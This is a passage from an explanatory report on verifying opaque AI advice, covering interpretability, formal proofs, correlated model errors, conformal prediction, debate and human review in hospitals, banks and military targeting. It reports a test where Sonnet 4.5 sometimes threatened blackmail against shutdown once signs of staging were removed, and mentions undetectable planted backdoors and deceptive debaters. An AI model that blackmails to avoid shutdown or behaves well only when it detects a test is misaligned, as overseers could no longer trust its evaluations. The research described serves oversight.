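Gurnee and colleagues report other limits. The lens finds only concepts with a single-word name, and it lists them without showing how they relate, so "spider" and "legs" appear side by side with no indication of which belongs to which. Some readings make no sense. The researchers don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model, because well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns. *Would this change your answer?* reports that interpretability tools brought no improvement in its evaluation of explanations for the small model Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched on.

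In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine and seems unaware of the danger. The words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the lens while the model is still reading the message. A hospital could use the lens to look for cases in which the model registers a danger but leaves it out of its reply. In finance, *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), by Hui Chen and colleagues, traced a language model's economic forecasts to internal concepts such as sentiment and technical analysis, and made the model more or less risk-averse by adjusting them. Both examples concern general language models, and neither is evidence that anyone can fully account for a diagnosis or a credit decision.

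The method has also helped explain how models behave when they recognise a test. In an invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, but never did. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes made the threat. Removing them may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the result suggests that its good behaviour in the test depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged.

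A buyer can run such experiments only with access to the network's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models usually don't provide. Anthropic has published code that works on models with public weights, so a bank that uses such a model could try the lens itself.

### Using an explanation to find a fault

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should put its effort into verifying the outputs of opaque models instead of trying to explain the models to their users, but it accepts that post-hoc explanation tools help developers find bugs. An explanation doesn't have to be right every time to help a developer, as long as it suggests something worth testing often enough to justify the effort.

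An explanation that points to a fault is more informative than a reassuring one. In an invented example, one X-ray network in five relies on a marker at the edge of the image rather than on the lungs. A heat map highlights the marker for 60% of the networks that rely on it and 5% of the others. If the map highlights the marker, the chance that the network relies on it rises from 20% to 75%. If the map highlights only the lungs, the chance falls to about 10%, which is still too high for a hospital to stop looking for the fault. A reassuring map is weak evidence whenever the method misses many of the faults.

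When a map looks suspicious, the hospital should run an experiment. It can cover the marker, or paste it onto X-rays of healthy patients, and see whether the network's scores change. If they change, the hospital has found a shortcut, whether or not the map was faithful in general. If they don't, the network may still be using a clue spread across the whole image, as in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, and a map of such a clue could look harmless.

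Even a perfect explanation of a network's decision would not show that the decision was right. If a clerk has put another customer's missed payments in an applicant's file, and the network refuses the applicant because of them, a faithful explanation will correctly identify those payments as the reason, even though the applicant never missed them.

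## Checking a single answer when the mechanism is unknown

Verification means establishing that one particular output is right, which even an excellent track record can't do. Suppose a network reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, including 882 of the 900 ordinary scans but only 68 of the 100 that show unusually dense tissue. The 95% average is accurate, yet a patient with dense tissue has about a one in three chance of a wrong reading. The hospital can find this out by splitting its record into smaller groups, but each smaller group contains fewer past cases, and a group narrowed to the current patient alone contains none.

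We can also be sure that an answer is right even when most answers from the same source are wrong. Someone who tries 1,000 combinations on a safe gets 999 of them wrong, but nobody doubts the one that opens the door. For a single output, average accuracy matters less than whether a check exists, how much work it takes and whether the result arrives before someone has to act.

### From proof to no check at all

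| How people can check the output | Example | When they get the result |
|---|---|---|
| By proof | A delivery schedule that must never overload a lorry | Before anyone acts |
| By a cheap test | A fraud alert, which a text message to the cardholder can settle | Within minutes or days |
| Only by later events | A forecast of next month's oil price | After the decision |
| Never | A forecast that an applicant would default, after the bank refuses the loan | Never |

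Afroogh and colleagues want institutions to put their effort into verification, which they define as qualified experts testing predictions against established knowledge and real-world outcomes. That works well for a lorry schedule or a fraud alert, but for an oil price forecast, the experts don't know the answer either, and the outcome comes too late to help with the decision.

### Proofs that a computer can check

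Mathematics has the clearest examples of answers that people can verify without knowing how they were produced. In Lean, a programming language, someone writes out a theorem and its proof, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. The program applies the same checks to every proof, so a checked proof from an opaque model deserves as much confidence as a checked proof from a professor.

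On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about one problem in eleven. That success rate is remarkable for research problems, though no bank would accept it from a fraud detector. It doesn't matter, however, for any result whose proof a computer has checked.

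Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version; people have to read the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts. A proof checker catches this kind of slip, because after a wrong sign the next step no longer follows. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version.

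Lean certifies only the statement and proof written in Lean, which may differ from those in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe an exchange in which a user gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The user asked for that proof in Lean, and the model returned a different, correct proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the model's proof, but this is not evidence that the user's proof was correct.

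Bastounis and colleagues found a similar gap in the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI announced in September 2026. To bound one quantity, OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker claim. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's method on another problem, because no computer has checked that method as written.

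Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate ambiguous mathematical prose in every case. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translations go wrong, but it is a good reason to have a person compare the code with the text.

Institutions can use proofs wherever they can state exactly which conditions a right answer must meet. A computer can confirm that a delivery schedule never overloads a lorry or sends two lorries to the same dock at once. But if a clerk types a bridge's weight limit as 40 tonnes when it is 14, the schedule can pass the check and still send a lorry that is too heavy over the bridge.

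### Where six kinds of advice fall

| Output | Check before anyone acts | What people learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour reading | A biopsy of the suspicious spot | Symptoms, if the network missed a cancer |
| Target identification | Another sensor or source, if there is time | Sometimes wreckage or records, sometimes nothing |
| Loan decision | The facts in the file, but not the forecast | Repayment or default, or nothing if the bank refused |
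| Price forecast | None | The price on the day |
| Prognosis | The test results behind it | What happened to the patient under treatment |
| Campaign plan | Distances, fuel and supplies | How the chosen plan turned out |

A tumour reading comes closest to being easy to check. A biopsy costs money and carries a small risk, but it is far less expensive and dangerous than treating a healthy person for cancer. It can check the reading only when the network reports a tumour, so a missed cancer is discovered only later.

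How easily a target identification can be checked depends on the question. An analyst can check whether a shape is a tank by sending a drone back for a better look, although the drone may warn the enemy and the tank may move. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is much harder to check before a strike, and perhaps nobody will ever find out afterwards.

Loan decisions and prognoses can usually be checked only against later events, and even those events can't verify a single forecast, because the forecast is a probability. If a network gives a borrower a 30% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the forecast may still have been correct. The bank can only check whether about three in ten borrowers with that forecast default. A doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years has the same problem. Treatment also changes the outcome, and the bank never sees whether refused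 applicants would have repaid. Price forecasts can be checked against the actual price, but only after the bank has traded, and one correct forecast can easily be luck.

A campaign plan is close to impossible to check as a whole. Staff can confirm that the trucks carry enough fuel for the distance, and a computer could prove it. But the war happens only once, so nobody learns how the rejected plans would have done, and a victory doesn't show that the chosen plan was better than the others.

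### Looking up the facts behind an answer

Staff can often check part of an answer even when they can't check all of it. If an applicant's file contains another customer's missed payments, a clerk can find the mistake in the lender's records and rerun the forecast. Language models make this easier if the bank requires them to cite a page for every fact, so the clerk can look each one up.

Checking the cited facts catches errors in them, but not errors in the model's conclusions. An intelligence summary may cite a real phone call and a real address, even though the man who made the call had moved out a month earlier. Tests of written reasoning have also shown that the facts a language model cites may not be the ones that determined its answer.

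Omissions are harder to find. A summary of a 200-page loan file can cite ten facts correctly and leave out a bankruptcy on page 140. The clerk would have to read the whole file to notice, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A bank can estimate how often the model leaves out something important by having somebody read a random sample of files in full, but this doesn't show whether the model has done so in a file outside the sample.

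### Asking a second model

A hospital might instead ask for a second opinion, from a person or another model. If each reader is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the errors tend to fall on the same cases, the share is higher:

both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each reader's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two readers who answer the same yes-or-no question, each with a 5% error rate:

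| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Readers disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.56 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

Agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 5% to 0.3% when errors are independent, but only to 3% when their correlation is 0.56.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91–93% of the time, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of three independent judges who are each 92% accurate would be right about 98% of the time, but the majority vote of these models was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, the vote was right 68% of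 the time, worse than the models' individual average of 71%.

Choosing models from different companies barely helped. On the same pairs, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were right only 66% of the time.

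Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would all disagree with a wrong key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which every model in a panel gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. The panel was right on two, where the grading was at fault. On the other four, the models had all made the same assumption, such as that an enthalpy (a measure of heat) should be reported per mole.

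*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more errors they shared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found shared confident errors across two companies' models, but there were only 12 shared wrong answers, so the result could have been chance. These studies used exam questions and similar tests, so errors on scans or loan files could be more or less correlated.

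The problem may be worse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events mislead people and models alike. A bank that asks three such models to forecast next month's price therefore learns little more than it would from asking one.

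A hospital can measure how often two readers make the same mistakes by running both on 1,000 past scans with known answers. If each reader is wrong on 50, independent readers would share two or three of those errors, while readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 would share about 29. If the correlation is high, a different kind of evidence will probably help more than a third opinion on the same image. For example, an ultrasound may show a tumour that both readers missed because dense tissue hid it. A human reader should also form an opinion before seeing the model's answer, which may sway their judgment.

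### Letting the model decline to answer

A model can also pass a case to a person instead of answering, which researchers call abstention. One common rule for deciding when it should abstain is to ask it the same question several times and accept the answer only if it stays the same.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested the rule of trusting an answer when repeated attempts agree, using medical exam questions and the small model Qwen3-8B. The model gave the same answer in all eight attempts on 746 questions from the MedQA set, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably do better, but repeating the question can't expose an error that the model learned in training and makes every time.

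They then challenged the unanimous answers. The system searched for documents that contradicted each answer, and the model answered eight more times using those documents. Depending on the test, 14% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. An answer that changes under challenge therefore deserves suspicion, but one that survives is only slightly more likely to be right than before. At these rates, surviving the challenge on MedQA would lower the chance of error from 13.4% to about 11% or 12%.

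Wang and colleagues combined the challenge with a check on whether the eight written justifications supported one another, and used the result to decide which questions the system should answer. A hospital sets a limit, such as 15% errors among the answers it receives, and tests a cutoff for the combined result on questions with known answers. Suppose the system answers 100 of them and gets 8 wrong. If its true error rate were 15%, it would get 8 or fewer wrong only 2.7% of the time, so the hospital can accept the cutoff. A hospital that tests several cutoffs needs stronger evidence for each, as with trading strategies.

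With the limit at 15%, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and declined the rest. It got 9.0% of the questions it answered wrong. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the questions used to set the cutoff.

Abstention also changes the work left for people. If a network clears the easy scans and refers the hard ones to a radiologist, the radiologist's average time per scan may rise from one minute to three. Somebody also has to decide what happens when no person is free. A hospital can ask a patient to wait for a radiologist, but a crew defending a ship from a missile cannot wait.

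### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed from the 1990s, has the model give a list of possible answers instead of one. The list is longer when the model is less certain, and the method guarantees how often the lists will contain the right answer. A hospital could, for example, ask for lists that miss the right diagnosis at most 10% of the time.

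1. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose cases played no part in training the network.
2. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. If the network gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30, so a high score means the network did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. Suppose that score is 0.85.
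4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the network gives at least 15%.

If the network gives a breathless patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure, 10% for a blood clot in the lung and 5% for anything else, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The hospital takes the 90th smallest of its 99 past scores as the cutoff because the new patient's score brings the total to 100. If she resembles the other 99 patients, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however the network works and however good it is, though a poor network produces longer lists. For *n* past cases and an error target *α*, the rank of the cutoff is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a target of 0.1%, that gives the 100th smallest of 99 scores,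 which doesn't exist, so the only safe list would contain every diagnosis. The hospital would need at least 999 past cases to rule out any diagnosis at that target.

The 90% is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 99 past cases. The cutoff that one hospital calculates from its own 99 cases will usually have a true coverage between about 83% and 95%. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a particular patient. If 10% of patients have dense tissue, the lists could contain the right answer for only 54% of those patients and 94% of the rest, and the average would still be 90%. The hospital can set a separate cutoff for patients with dense tissue if it has enough such past cases, but Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021) proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

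The doctor also needs to look at what the list leaves out. In the example, it leaves out a blood clot in the lung, although the network estimates a 10% chance that the patient has one, and an untreated clot can kill. Conformal prediction controls how often the right answer is missing, but it treats all missing answers alike unless the hospital builds the difference in harm into the score.

The 90% applies to all the lists together, so lists with a single answer may be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 60 lists in 100 have one entry, 40 have several, and 10 in total omit the right answer. If all ten have one entry, a hospital that acts on single-entry lists and sends the other cases to a person will act on a wrong answer one time in six. Limiting errors among the answers that people act on requires a method like that of Wang and colleagues.

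Both methods also fail if the new cases differ from the old ones. A bank that sets its cutoff for price forecasts in a calm year will miss far more than 10% of prices in a crash. A lender can calculate scores only for the applicants it accepted.

### Training models to give answers people can check

Some researchers train models to supply a proof with each answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, applied this to the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 1,071 and 462, a model could answer 21 and give the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 as proof. A clerk can check the equation and confirm that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no larger number can divide both. The clerk can be certain of the answer without knowing how the model found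 it.

Lean makes the same approach possible for much harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned by attempting proofs and receiving a reward when Lean accepted one. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented written attempts at ten research problems and noted that they were hard to verify without expert review.

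Few questions in a bank or hospital have formal proofs, so researchers have also tried to make ordinary written reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could verify. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, which made the weaker model harder to fool. People working under a time limit judged the honest solutions more accurately after this training, but they got worse at spotting the deliberately wrong ones. The method also produced about half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone.

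In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a person who couldn't settle the question alone. The person only has to see which side can't meet the other's objections. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help, and 88% of the time after reading a debate between models that could quote the story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people with strong opinions about COVID-19 judged claims about the disease roughly ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single model. Those who started out sceptical of mainstream views gained less.

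These experiments used questions with known answers, and the judges could often check a quotation. A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, leaving the honest side knowing that one is wrong but unable to find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published rules for a debate that an honest side can win without using much more computing than its opponent, but their proof requires that small errors in judging the steps don't change the final answer much. Debate is also limited when both sides hold the same false belief, since neither will attack it. Wang and colleagues cite 2026 work showing that models in a debate can agree on an answer while their reasons still conflict, so an institution should check the reasons even when the debaters agree.

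Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a behaviour that no practical test of its outputs will find.

### Advice that nobody can check in time

An institution often has most to gain from advice that its own people couldn't have worked out or can't check before they must act. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists will not release it until they are convinced it is correct. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result in OpenAI's earlier October release took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro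 thinking. Models can therefore produce such arguments much faster than experts can read them.

The physicists can take as long as they need to check an answer, but an officer with 72 seconds for each target faces a tradeoff that nobody has a general way to avoid. If he accepts only the recommendations he can check in that time, he gives up much of what the software was supposed to add. If he also accepts the others, he relies on the software's track record, which provides the least evidence about unusual cases.

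The staff can sometimes ask the model for a smaller claim that they can check. A commander who can't verify a campaign plan can ask which assumption the plan depends on most. If the answer is that a certain bridge will carry tanks, engineers can inspect the bridge. The model may be wrong about which assumption matters most, but the commander will at least know whether the bridge can carry tanks.

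## Giving a person the power to overrule the model

When an institution can't check a model's advice in time, it usually has a person accept or reject each recommendation. People hope this reviewer will stop the errors that testing didn't prevent. The institution can measure how many errors she stops and what the review costs.

### What a reviewer catches

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer spends two minutes on each recommendation and rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

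| | Model alone | Model with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 50 | 20 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 95 |
| Review time | None | 33 hours |

The review takes more than four working days, or about 67 minutes for each of the 30 errors she catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to the 125 recommendations she rejects. If each goes to a specialist who finds the right answer, 20 errors remain, but the institution needs 125 extra opinions. If a rejection reverses the decision, as when a loan officer turns an approval into a refusal, the 95 correct recommendations she rejected become new errors, and the total rises from 50 to 115. In that case, the review helps only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

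The same reviewer becomes less useful as the model improves. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and her accuracy stayed the same, she would catch six and reject 99 good ones. She would probably catch fewer than six, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers searching cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

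Accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias, and rejecting it when it is right is called algorithm aversion. Either mistake can cause deaths. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected that identification.

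### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Each person saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They measured bias only in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

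| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted, with right or wrong advice from the algorithm | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed bad advice. The last row comes from a separate analysis of 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The 95% range is 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets.

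The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an algorithm, which gives about 524 trials with algorithmic advice. The paper's count is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. If so, many of the 229 "rejections" came from cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

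The two groups differed in more than military training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time ChatGPT had made AI familiar to millions of people. The researchers argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter, because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. The difference in skill may matter more. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%, about what guessing between two options would give. The researchers adjusted for this, but people who can do a task have a much better reason to keep their own answer.

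Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. The description made almost no difference to the public. An institution would want people to respond as the cadets did, but in this experiment the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other. If reviewers rely on a supplier's claim about testing, somebody needs to have checked it.

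Other volunteers have deferred far more than the cadets did. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people glimpsed a target, judged whether it was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, yet when it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases. The difference probably depends a lot on how well each group could judge the target for themselves.

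### A replica of a targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel judged proposed strikes in simulated scenarios. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

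Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. Giving them more detailed information removed the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

The experiment measured officers' willingness to approve a strike, which is different from their ability to tell a good target from a bad one. More detail could make officers accept right and wrong recommendations equally often, and an army that wanted faster approvals could add detail just to get them. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and no commander was waiting for more targets.

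### Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation of Lavender, the Israeli program discussed earlier, described much less scrutiny. An officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person Lavender had marked was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes a name, it would take 60 officers to finish in the same time.

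The army disputes this account as well. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the army said in June 2024 that an authorised officer also had to approve each target after the analyst's independent check. In September 2026, in response to the film *NAZA*, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

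Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent analysis and officers under pressure can skip it. Records of how long each review took and how many names the officers rejected would settle much of the dispute.

The experiments can't settle this, because an officer who relies on a program may be following policy. According to Abraham's sources, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the program had chosen each name. An officer who follows that policy may be as sceptical of machines as the people in *Black Box Warfare*. Similarly, if senior officers set procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the result to those senior officers, not to the operator's automation bias.

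Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when an army approves thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature on each strike gives very little information about who is being killed or on what scale. The article is a fierce attack on the war, but this point doesn't depend on accepting the rest of it. Someone who reviews cases one at a time doesn't see the total. A loan officer could approve 500 sensible loans without noticing that the model had directed half the bank's money to one town.

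Reviewers also can't overrule a model about something it never shows them. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. She can reject the suggestion, but the software has already determined which options she considers. Kahn and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this kind of error, because people reconsidered their answers only after receiving advice.

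### Explanations that failed to protect doctors

Hospitals have better evidence than armies about what happens when the model is wrong. In the 2023 *JAMA* paper *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

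| Help from a model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The researchers had given each biased model a fixed fault, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. An alert clinician could have noticed this and ignored the advice. But the maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that a model could be biased in this way.

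So an explanation can point to the fault and still not help the reader. This fits *Black Box Warfare*, where more information changed how often people accepted advice. Neither study provides evidence that it made them much better at picking out the bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs get people to check an output independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple, or too demanding to follow, can increase misplaced trust.

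Experience gives some protection against following a model's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated 50 mammograms, though the researchers had made up the ratings. Very experienced radiologists got 82% right when the rating they saw was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

### Doctors using language models

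Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4, then the leading language model, and half had only their usual reference sources. The typical score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, yet giving doctors access to it improved their scores little, if at all.

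A second trial, published in 2025, asked 92 doctors about treatment instead of diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as the model alone. They also took roughly two minutes longer per case than the doctors without it.

Both trials used written cases with known answers, and the model was mostly right. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the model is wrong. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small, but it suggests that a general course on AI isn't enough to make doctors catch a model's mistakes.

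### Losing the skill needed to overrule

Using the model may also weaken a reviewer's own ability. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, looking only at colonoscopies done without it. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

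This study was observational, so it doesn't establish that the software caused the drop. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. Patients weren't randomly assigned to have the software or not, so the two groups may have differed. The study is still a good reason for a hospital to check its own figures.

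If relying on the model erodes people's skills, the case for a human reviewer weakens a little each year. A hospital that compares doctors with and without the model only in the first month would miss this, and would not learn how much skill its staff had lost until the software failed.

### When a person makes the model worse

Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 75% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 675 and both are wrong in 25. They disagree in the other 300, where the model is right 225 times and the doctor 75 times. The pair's accuracy depends on how the doctor settles those disagreements.

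| What the doctor does when she disagrees with the model | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 750 |
| Tosses a coin | 825 |
| Keeps her answer in 60% of the cases where she is right and 30% where she is wrong | 878 |
| Always follows the model | 900 |
| Keeps her answer in 60% of the cases where she is right and 10% where she is wrong | 923 |

The doctor improves on the model only if she can tell when she is right to disagree with it. If she keeps her answer in 60% of the disagreements where she is right, she can keep it in at most 20% of those where she is wrong without doing worse than the model. This takes good judgement about when the model fails as well as about the patient. Someone much worse than the model at the task often lacks both.

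*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with a model did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the model improved results when people were better than the model, but adding people made results worse when the model was better. Combining the two led to losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved producing something, such as a text.

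Those experiments came before today's language models, but newer ones have had similar results. In a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, Selin Everett and colleagues used a system that compared each clinician's diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the system's opinion before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, against 75% for clinicians with ordinary references. This design brought clinicians close to the model's own score of 90% but not above it, and the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant.

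A doctor who reviews a model's decisions may be worth keeping even if she slightly lowers average accuracy, as long as the errors she catches are the fatal ones or patients need someone who can listen to an objection. An institution that keeps her to prevent fatal errors should count how many she catches.

### Designing a review that works

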